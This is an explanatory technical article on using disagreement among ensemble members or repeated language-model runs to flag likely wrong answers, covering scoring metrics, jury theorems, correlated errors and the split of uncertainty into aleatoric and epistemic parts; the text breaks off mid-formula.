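# Ensemble disagreement as a signal that a particular model answer is wrong

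## What is ensemble disagreement, and how is an error flag scored?

Ensemble disagreement is the extent to which several models, or several runs of one model, give different answers to the same input. Engineers use it as a warning sign because they can detect it without knowing the correct answer. If a question has one correct answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong.

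Suppose five language models answer a multiple-choice question from a specialist medical examination. Three choose B and two choose D. Because the models disagree, the system withholds B, the most common answer, and sends the question to a doctor. On the next question, all five models choose A, and the system accepts it without review.

In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, five models answered 203 questions five times each. The most frequent of the 25 answers was right on 84.2% of the questions, barely better than the best single model's 84.0%. Voting therefore still left about 32 questions with a wrong answer. An error flag is meant to pick out those 32 without also picking out too many of the other 171.

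Disagreement is also used to decide which items go to human reviewers. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three language models judged 20,000 items for compliance with the International Financial Reporting Standards, the accounting rules used in many company reports. The models agreed on 11,161 items. They split two to one on 8,795 and three ways on 44, and only these items went to human annotators.

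An ensemble is a group of models, runs or promptings, and each one is a member. A disagreement score is a number for one input that increases as the members' answers differ more. It is label-free, meaning it can be computed from the answers alone, without knowing which one is correct. Error detection means using such a score to rank or flag individual answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Where the members come from

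The usual way to build an ensemble of neural networks is to train the same network several times. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) started each network from different random weights and shuffled the training examples differently for each. They used five networks by default. The trained networks differ because training can reach many solutions that fit the data about equally well.

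Bootstrap resampling is an older method, familiar from ensembles of decision trees. Each member trains on a random draw with replacement from the full training set. On average, such a draw contains 63% of the distinct examples (1 − 1/e), and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their networks did worse with it than with the full data. Wai, Boyer and Kolemen (2022), in *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, used a milder version to predict the state of the plasma in a fusion experiment. They trained five networks, each on a random 90% of the available discharges.

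Some ensemble members need no extra training. Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step. If it stays on at test time, the same network gives a slightly different answer on every pass, and each pass can count as a member. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can also serve as members.

Language models offer more ways to build an ensemble. A language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* had models classify each police incident narrative ten times and used the count for the most common label as a guide to which narratives a person should read. The prompt can also vary. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compares a model's choices across eight presentations of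 one question. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) prompted one model as five "simulated annotators", each with a different set of example judgments.

Finally, the members can be separate models from separate developers. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a second model, brought in to save money, disagreed with the first on one unit of a migration task, which exposed an accepted translation that was silently wrong. The second model doesn't have to produce its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses the probability that a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer, and counts a low probability as disagreement.

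These methods differ a lot in how much compute they need and how much their members' answers can vary. Ten samples from one model all come from the same weights, so they share whatever that model learned wrongly. Training the members separately reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, that highly correlated members produce a narrow spread even when their common prediction is inaccurate.

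### Two simple scores

For answers that fall into categories, the simplest score is the share of members outside the largest group:

disagreement = 1 − (size of the largest group) / (number of members)

The disagreement score is one minus the share of votes for the most common answer, so a split of three against two gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. With repeated samples from one language model, that share is called self-consistency. The score is coarse because five members can produce only five values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and a split of three against two gets the same 0.4 as a split of three, one and one. For free text, someone must first decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. Two different answers may also both be acceptable, as with two working versions of one program, and then their disagreement does not indicate an error.

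The usual score for numerical predictions is the variance, which is the sum of the members' squared distances from the average prediction, divided by the number of members minus one. Suppose five networks predict the drag coefficients of two cars. For the first car they predict 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, so the variance is 0.00005 and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.007. For the second they predict 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, so the average is still 0.30 but the standard deviation is about 0.047. An engineer who can run only one full simulation would run it on the second car. Tangsali and colleagues describe this use, with the spread over a whole predicted field condensed into one score per case.

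Members may also output an uncertainty estimate with each answer. In the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each network predicts a number and a variance. The total variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the members' predictions around their mean, and only the second part is disagreement. Classifiers that output probabilities allow a similar split, with mutual information as the disagreement part.

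### One answer or the whole model

Disagreement can also help estimate how accurate a model is on average. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on naming the direction of each symbol on eye-test charts. Across the eight model-mode combinations, the share of readings on which a model agreed with the majority of the whole pool tracked its accuracy almost exactly (a correlation of 0.998). For example, one model in its fast mode agreed with the majority on 44.2% of readings and was right on 43.0%.

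A high correlation between average agreement and average accuracy helps someone choose a model without an answer key, but it doesn't show whether a model misread a particular symbol on a chart. The averages can also match when agreement fails to identify individual errors. On one chart, every symbol pointed right and the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so agreement and accuracy would match there because of that tendency. To detect errors, a score must separate wrong answers from right ones within a single model's output, and a high correlation between averages doesn't establish that it can.

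### Counting hits and misses

Scoring an error flag requires a test set with known correct answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the flag marks 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A person then reviews 150 answers, and 40% of the flags are correct. The system accepts the other 850 answers, of which 40 (4.7%) are wrong.

Without any flag, the error rate was 10%. Choosing 150 answers at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the error rate among the rest at 10%, so the flag does much better than chance, but it still misses four in ten errors. Whether this is good enough depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm an undetected error does, neither of which can be determined from the score.

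Real results can be close to these numbers. In *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) had three openly available language models classify 470 peer-review comments by whether they check a paper's claims or judge its value, and compared the result with the most common label from five human annotators. The models disagreed on 69 comments, which included 30 of the 47 mismatches with the human label, so 43% of the flags were correct. The other 17 mismatches were among the 401 unanimous comments, a mismatch rate of 4.2%.

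The second panel consisted of three stronger commercial models. It made 40 errors, compared with the first panel's 47, but it also split less often, on 40 comments, and only 17 of its errors were on those comments. That left 23 errors among 430 unanimous comments, or 5.3%. The more accurate panel therefore had the higher error rate among its unflagged answers. The numbers are small, and the five annotators all agreed on only 352 of the 470 comments, so some of these errors are open to dispute. Still, the comparison illustrates why accuracy and error detection need to be measured separately.

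### AUROC and the base rate

The counts above are for one cut-off, "review every split". To judge a score over all possible cut-offs, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

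The flag in the worked example marks 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Its AUROC is the probability that, in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it marks only the wrong one, plus half the probability that it treats both alike. The first probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the second is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.77 for Na and Kim's open panel and 0.69 for the commercial one.

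This calculation never used the number of wrong answers. That makes AUROC convenient for comparing scores across data sets, but it hides the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong to begin with. Here is the same flag, still with an AUROC of 0.75, on three models of different quality:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Answers sent to review | Share of flags that are correct | Error rate among accepted answers |
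| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 105 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 150 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 400 | 300 | 80% | 22.9% |

In the first row, a reviewer reads about 17 flagged answers for every error. In the last row, nearly every flagged answer is wrong, but more than a fifth of the answers the system accepts are wrong too. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize AUROC because it does not account for how well the underlying model performs.

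A common supplement is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of errors caught. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) recommends it when wrong and right answers differ greatly in number. But this area depends on the base rate, and for a random flag it equals the error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that it can therefore rise because the flag got better or because the model got worse. In an extreme case from *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one method scored 73% on a model with false content in 76.5% of its answers, while its AUROC was 37%, well below the 50% expected from a random flag.

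The precision of an AUROC estimate also depends on the size of the test set, especially the size of the smaller class. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four error detectors on two small language models, with 200 trivia questions per model. The models got so few questions right that each comparison included only 5 to 12 correct answers, and the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. When the intervals are that wide, a difference of 0.05 between two detectors is very weak evidence that one is better.

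### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve takes the base rate into account. It is built by accepting answers one at a time, from lowest to highest disagreement. Coverage is the share of all answers accepted so far, and risk (in full, selective risk) is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The worked example gives one point on such a curve, with a coverage of 85% and a risk of 4.7%. At full coverage, risk always equals the model's ordinary error rate, here 10%. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reports one such point, giving the share of questions on which all eight presentations led to the same choice and the accuracy on those questions.

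The curve can be used to compare two scores at the same coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) made this comparison for an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, rejecting images by the variance across dropout passes left an error rate above 20%. Rejecting them by the network's own highest output probability, which takes a single pass and no ensemble, left an error rate of 10%. On two smaller image collections, the curves for the two scores were nearly identical.

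The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A lower AURC is good for the user, but it doesn't prove that the error flag is better. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single model, which lowers its whole curve. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) explains that this can happen even if the ensemble is no better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones.

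Traub and colleagues also argue that the averaging in the AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. If the first accepted answer is wrong, the risk is 1/1 at that point, and the same error then adds 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the list grows. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place raises the AURC about eleven times as much as an error in place 500. They propose dividing the accepted errors by the total number of answers rather than the number accepted, which in the worked example gives 40/1,000, or 4%. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in place 500.

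Vote shares are also hard to evaluate because many answers tie. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation of AURC accepted tied answers one at a time, in arbitrary order, which added considerable noise. Five members can produce at most five different vote shares, so the risk-coverage curve has at most five real points, and a careful evaluation uses only those.

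### Setting the threshold

A threshold turns the disagreement score into a decision about whether to flag an answer. A team can sometimes set a threshold without labels. For example, if it has time to review 150 answers a day, it can take the 150 with the highest disagreement. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) also builds a review queue without labels, using the cases on which two model configurations differ. The comparison shows how much work the queue will create, but it gives no error rate because there were no human reference answers.

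Someone has to label a sample of answers to set a threshold with a known error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure, usable with any score, that searches for the threshold that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping an upper bound on the true error rate, computed from the labelled sample, below a target. The bound is needed because the error rate in a small sample can be well below the true rate. If a person checks 100 accepted answers and finds no error, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence). Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to a classifier with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 labelled images and the classifier's highest output probability as the score. With a target of 1% error, the system accepted 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96%.

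Jung and colleagues show that a confidence threshold can often miss its target if it is set without a margin for sampling error. They used language models to compare pairs of summaries, and wanted the accepted judgements to match the human majority at least 90% of the time. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a threshold of 0.9 on the model's unadjusted confidence met that target in only 42.0% of runs. Choosing the threshold for the same model on 500 human-labelled cases, but without the margin, met it in 47.5%. Their own method added the margin and passed uncertain cases from cheaper models to stronger ones. It met the target in 90.8% of runs but accepted 55.7% of cases, compared with 89.6% for the unadjusted threshold.

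Both guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the labelled ones, so a new type of question needs new labels. The labelled sample must also include answers that the system accepts. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, human annotators labelled only the items on which the models disagreed, so their labels cannot be used to estimate the error rate among the 11,161 unanimous items.

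## Why would disagreement indicate an error, and why does agreement not rule one out?

When a question has one right answer, a split vote sets a minimum on how many members are wrong. Sort the members into groups by the answer they gave. Only one group can be right, so the number of right members can't exceed the size of the largest group. If that group holds a share s of the members, then

share of members that are wrong ≥ 1 − s

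The vote-share disagreement score is the smallest share of members that could be wrong, so a score of 0.4 means that at least 40% of the members are wrong, whatever the right answer is.

The minimum applies to the members as a group and does not show whether the majority answer is wrong. After a four-to-one split, the four may be right, the one may be right, or all five may be wrong. When all members agree, s is 1 and the minimum is zero, so they may all be right or all be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build alarms for language-model judges. An alarm goes off when no possible answer key would let every judge reach a required accuracy. If the judges agree on everything, a key that matches their answers would give them all full marks, so the alarm does not go off.

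### The same limit for numerical predictions

For numerical predictions there is an exact equation, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for ensembles of neural networks. Let y be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i, and m the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of fᵢ − m, and it vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

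(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − m)²

In words, the squared error of the average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus their variance. (The variance here divides by the number of members, not by one less.)

Five networks predicted drag coefficients of 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 for the car. The predictions average 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0018. If a full simulation gives 0.33, the members' mean squared error is 0.0027. This exceeds the variance by 0.0009, which is the square of the average's error, 0.03.

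The members' own errors also grow with disagreement, because the squared error of the average prediction can't be negative and the members' mean squared error is therefore at least as large as their variance. The minus sign therefore doesn't mean that the average prediction is better on inputs with more disagreement. This lower bound is the numerical counterpart of the vote-share minimum, and it also applies only to the members. If the simulation had given 0.30, the average would have been exactly right despite the wide spread.

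The variance does not measure an error common to all members. Adding the same amount to every prediction moves the average by that amount but leaves every distance from the average unchanged. For the other car, the predictions ran from 0.29 to 0.31, with a variance of 0.00004. That variance would be the same whether the true value were 0.30 or 0.35, though at 0.35 the average would be off by 0.05. Krogh and Vedelsby note that strongly biased networks agree even on inputs outside their training data. In their test, where five small networks learned a square wave, error and disagreement were strongly but not perfectly correlated.

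*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves a similar equation for classifiers that choose between two options. When two members differ on an input, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of inputs on which both are wrong is therefore their average error rate minus half the share on which they differ. Suppose two members differ on 10% of inputs. If their average error rate is 5%, they are never wrong together, but if it is 20%, they are wrong together on 15% of inputs. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but the rate is 10% in both cases, so it does not show how often both members are wrong.

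### Condorcet's jury theorem

Treating agreement as evidence that an answer is right requires an assumption about how the members err. The classic version is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a choice between two options in which each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters and 94.2% with five.

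An error flag needs a different number, the probability that the majority is right given the vote on one particular question. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula:

probability that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

Here p is each voter's accuracy, q is 1 − p, and d is the margin of the vote. With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

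For five members who are each right 80% of the time, still with two options and independent errors, the formula gives:

| Vote | Share of questions | Chance that the majority is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 0.1% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 1.5% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 20% |

Flagging only the 3–2 votes would catch 88% of the majority's errors and send about a quarter of the questions to review. The majority answer is right in 80% of 3–2 votes, the same accuracy as a single member, so four out of five flags would be false alarms.

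All of this depends on independence, which requires more than a lack of communication. Voters who never talk to each other can still err together if the same misleading witness persuades them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make errors positively correlated. Neural networks that never exchange answers can likewise make the same error because they receive the same blurred photograph or learned from the same mislabelled examples.

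Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, replace Condorcet's independence condition with a weaker one, in which jurors all see the same evidence and their votes are independent only given that evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The 2002 working paper gives an example of misleading evidence, an innocent person's hair blown to the crime scene by the wind. If the evidence misleads in 5% of cases, extra jurors can't raise the majority's accuracy above 95% in the long run.

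Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar limit for language models that approve or reject an item. In the simplest version of their model, a member's judgement is the sum of a component common to all members and a component of its own. The individual components cancel out in a large committee, but the common one remains. With members of accuracy p and a correlation ρ between their underlying judgements, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

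Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, close to the average that Li and Hai estimated between openly available models from different families, this comes to about 14%. An unlimited number of members would thus remove less than a third of a single member's 20% error rate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the same kind of loss as a smaller number of independent votes.

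### How a shared error changes a unanimous answer

Suppose five members answer questions with four options, and each member is right 80% of the time. How often is a unanimous answer wrong?

Assume first that the errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options.

- All five members are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768.
- One member picks a particular wrong option with probability 0.2/3 = 1/15.
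- All five pick that option with probability (1/15)⁵ = 1/759,375.
- There are three wrong options, so the members agree on a wrong answer with probability 3/759,375, or about 0.000004.
- The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is 0.00000395 / (0.32768 + 0.00000395), which is about 1 in 83,000.

With two options, the same members would agree on a wrong answer in about one of every 1,000 unanimous votes. With four options, this would be 81 times rarer because, if all five err, each of the other four has only a one-in-three chance of picking the same wrong option as the first.

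Now assume that a common cause makes all five members give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions. Their errors on the other 95% remain independent, and each member's overall accuracy stays at 80%.

- To keep that accuracy, each member must be right on 0.80/0.95 = 84.2% of the other questions.
- All five are right with probability 0.95 × 0.842⁵ = 0.402.
- They agree on a wrong answer by chance with probability 0.95 × 3 × (0.158/3)⁵, or about 0.000001.
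- They agree on a wrong answer because of the shared error with probability 0.05.
- The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.402) = 0.11, or about 1 in 9.

The second result doesn't depend much on how the members behave on the other questions. Real tests contain many easy questions that all members get right, so correct unanimous answers are probably more common than in this example. But five members who are each right 80% of the time can't all be right on more than 80% of the questions, so at least 0.05/0.85, or 1 in 17, of the unanimous answers would still be wrong.

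The members are equally accurate in both versions of the example, so accuracy alone doesn't make agreement informative. Agreement is informative if members rarely give the same wrong answer, compared with how often they all give the right one. Members don't have to be fully independent for this to hold. If they find the same questions difficult but choose different wrong answers, a vote will still expose many of their errors. A team needs questions with known answers to measure how often members share an error.

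Adding more members doesn't solve the problem. In the second version, twenty members would agree unanimously on only 8% of the questions, and 62% of those unanimous answers would be wrong. This is because correct unanimity becomes rarer with each independent member, while the shared errors stay at 5% of questions. The 62% figure assumes that the remaining questions are equally hard, and many easy questions would lower it a lot.

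Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in repeated measurements. In their example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot was made in Britain or Italy errs 30% of the time. But on 1% of pots, an unusual manufacturing process makes the test point to Britain with 90% probability, wherever the pot comes from. A British origin is about 95% probable after five out of five results for Britain, but only about 62% probable after twenty out of twenty, because a test that errs so often would hardly ever give twenty identical results on an ordinary pot. Li and Hai describe a related case in which models' judgements are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, so unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good.

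One can also try to choose ensemble members that rarely err together. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) trained ten image classifiers and collected labelled images that all ten got right. They then looked for slightly altered versions of these images that both networks in a pair misclassified, using software that can prove whether such versions exist. They swapped the networks that most often shared errors for others from the ten, which could significantly improve the ensemble's accuracy on altered images. The method needs correct labels, and it only searches close to images that every network already classifies correctly.

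### Members as samples of plausible models

Bayesian statistics offers another reason to pay attention to disagreement. A training set is usually compatible with many different models, and a Bayesian gives each one a probability, called the posterior, that depends on how well the model fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. The members of an ensemble can serve as samples from this distribution, so the more they disagree, the less the data determine the answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the variance of an ensemble in these terms, as a measure of the discrepancy between the most probable candidate models.

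For numerical predictions, the Bayesian reading also gives an expected error size. If the truth is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, with variance σ², the average of N members has an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/N. The first term comes from the truth's distance from the centre of the distribution, and the second from the sampling error of the average. With five members, the total is 1.2σ². If the members instead scattered independently around the truth, as Condorcet's voters do, it would be σ²/5, one sixth as much. For the car with the wide spread, the typical error would be about 0.05 on the Bayesian reading and 0.02 if the members scattered around the truth.

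The main objection to relying on disagreement is that all the sampled models may come from a wrong model class. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, call a model class misspecified if it doesn't contain the best possible predictor. They accept that disagreement between models that fit the data is a strong sign of ignorance, but argue that the variance of the models' predictions leaves out the ignorance that comes from misspecification.

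Suppose the true relation is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and each ensemble member is a straight line fitted to a different random sample of points. As the samples grow, all the lines approach the best linear fit, y = x − 1/6, and the variance between them goes to zero. But at x = 0 they all predict about −0.17 when the true value is 0, and more data won't correct this error. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) reports the same outcome for a classification problem, where an ensemble trained on a large data set converged to a highly confident but incorrect solution. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) attributes this kind of failure to ensembles usually taking all their members from one model class.

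Neural networks, unlike straight lines, can approximate almost any function if they are large enough. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, accept that many networks can therefore represent the true relation, but argue that finite training data and regularization, meaning techniques that favour simpler functions, can each still push all members towards the same wrong function. They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data in which the true curve oscillates rapidly on the left and is simple on the right. On the left, where there was almost no noise, the networks systematically missed the curve, yet the variance between them stayed low.

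Lahlou and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the size of the first model's error directly. Such a model can learn where all ensemble members tend to be wrong together, but only from inputs whose true outcomes are known.

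## How is a model's ignorance separated from ambiguity in the input?

A model can be unsure of an answer because the input is ambiguous or because its training did not prepare it for that input. If a smudge makes a handwritten digit look equally like a 1 and a 7, training the model on more examples won't reveal which digit the writer meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input or its label.

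Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like an American 7. A network trained only on American handwriting may be unsure how to read such a digit, although a European reader would not be. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data or a better model. Adding labelled European digits to the training set would probably help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects this definition in its title.

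### The entropy split

For classifiers that output probabilities, the usual way to separate the two is to use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability. With two possible answers, it is at most 1 bit, when each has a probability of 0.5. The calculation for one input goes as follows:

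1. Average the members' probabilities for each answer.
2. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities. This is the predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty.
3. Compute the entropy of each member's own probabilities, and average these entropies over the members. The result measures aleatoric uncertainty.
4. Subtract the average member entropy from the predictive entropy. The difference is the mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

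In short,

predictive entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

Mutual information can't be negative, because the average of several distributions has at least as much entropy as the distributions have on average. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. If one member is right and each is equally likely to be the one, mutual information is how much learning which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average.

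The formula comes from active learning, the problem of choosing which examples a person should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to choose the input whose label would remove the most uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly means updating the model for every candidate input and possible label, then estimating an entropy over all the parameters. But mutual information is symmetric, so the label carries as much information about the parameters as they carry about the label. They could therefore compute the same quantity from the entropies of the predictions, which takes only a few operations for two classes. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

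One test in "Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" placed a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing points by predictive entropy alone worked poorly there, because that score is high for noisy points even when their labels would teach the model nothing. BALD avoids this problem by subtracting the average entropy of the members' predictions. Averaged across all the paper's classification data sets, every other method needed more labels than BALD to reach the same accuracy.

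Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the same equation and called its two parts aleatoric and epistemic. They tested it on an artificial curve with 750 data points. The noise was strongest in the middle, where there were many points, and the data were sparse on either side. Mutual information was highest where the data were sparse, while total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They then used each score to choose new points to label on three artificial problems. Mutual information led to better predictions than total uncertainty on two of them and to about the same on the third.

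### Three inputs and two members

Suppose two networks classify digits as either 7 or 1. The table gives the probability each network assigns to 7 on three inputs, and the resulting entropies in bits.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: smudged digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: European 1, networks differ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
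| C: European 1, networks agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

On input A, both networks give each digit a probability of 0.5. The average is also 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit. The mutual information is the difference between the two, 0 bits, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

The averaged probabilities are the same on input B, since (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5, so the predictive entropy is again 1 bit. But each network gives one answer a probability of 0.99, so its own entropy is only −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits count as epistemic.

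The ensemble's answer is equally likely to be wrong on A and B if the averaged probabilities are accurate, because they give each digit a probability of one half in both cases. Someone who wants to catch errors should therefore flag both. Mutual information alone would flag only B, and its advantage in choosing training examples doesn't necessarily carry over to error detection. Separating ignorance from ambiguity is more useful for deciding what to do after flagging. On A, a reviewer would need a cleaner copy of the digit or some context, such as the rest of a postcode. On B, a reviewer who knows European handwriting could identify the digit, and similar examples would be worth adding to the training set.

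On input C, both networks assign a probability of 0.99 to 7, but the digit is a 1. The predictive entropy is only 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero, so neither part of the split reveals the error. All of this uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although the error comes from ignorance of a style of handwriting. If the probabilities were accurate, the networks would be wrong on one in a hundred inputs with these outputs. If they misread nearly every European 1 this way, the error rate on those digits would be far higher, but the scores would be the same because none of the formulas uses the correct answer.

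### Other disagreement scores

Mutual information requires the members' probabilities. Two common scores need only their votes:

- The variation ratio is another name for the vote-share disagreement score.
- Vote entropy is the entropy of the vote shares. Unlike the variation ratio, it takes into account how the minority votes are distributed. With five members, it is 0.97 bits for a split of three against two and 1.37 bits for a split of three, one and one.

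A third alternative, average pairwise divergence, uses the probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from one distribution p to another q is Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. The score is the average of this divergence over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself.

The table compares all four on the inputs above and on a fourth input, where one network gives a 7 a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49.

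| Input | Variation ratio | Vote entropy | Pairwise divergence | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 0.50 and 0.50 | depends on how ties break | depends on how ties break | 0 | 0 |
| Near tie: 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| B: 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.92 |
| C: 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote scores ignore how confident each member is. They give the near tie and input B the same score, although the networks hardly differ on the near tie and contradict each other on input B. Houlsby and colleagues make this criticism of query by committee, an older method that labels the inputs with the most evenly split votes. Query by committee performed poorly on their noisy artificial data but was often only slightly worse than BALD elsewhere. Votes are also practical because they are available from a model that returns only an answer. If every member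 put all its probability on its chosen answer, the average member entropy would be zero and vote entropy would equal mutual information. Using vote entropy to measure ignorance therefore means treating each member as certain.

Mutual information and pairwise divergence both exclude uncertainty that all members share, as on input A. They differ mainly in how they respond to extreme probabilities. Suppose both networks become more confident on input B, and their probabilities move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001. Mutual information rises from 0.92 to just under 1 bit, its maximum for two members. Pairwise divergence rises from 3.25 to 6.64 bits and has no upper limit, so a few very small probabilities can dominate it.

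Malinin and Gales (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that pairwise divergence is never smaller than mutual information, and that only mutual information adds to the average member entropy to give exactly the total uncertainty. On input B, adding pairwise divergence instead gives 3.33 bits, although an answer with two options can't have more than 1 bit of entropy.

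### The variance split

For numerical predictions, the total variance of a deep ensemble splits in the same way. If each member i outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², then

total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − m)²

Here m is the average of the members' means. The average of the members' own variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues derive the equation from the law of total variance.

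For example, take the five networks that predicted drag coefficients from 0.24 to 0.36 for one car and from 0.29 to 0.31 for the other. Suppose they were trained on wind-tunnel measurements, and each network outputs a standard deviation of 0.02 for measurement noise, a variance of 0.0004. For the first car, the variance of the means is 0.0018, so the total variance is 0.0022 and 82% of it is epistemic. For the second, the variance of the means is 0.00004, so the total variance is 0.00044 and 9% of it is epistemic. Training on more data from similar cars could improve the first prediction a lot but the second very little.

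A network can learn to predict its variance without any labels for uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each network to minimize

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

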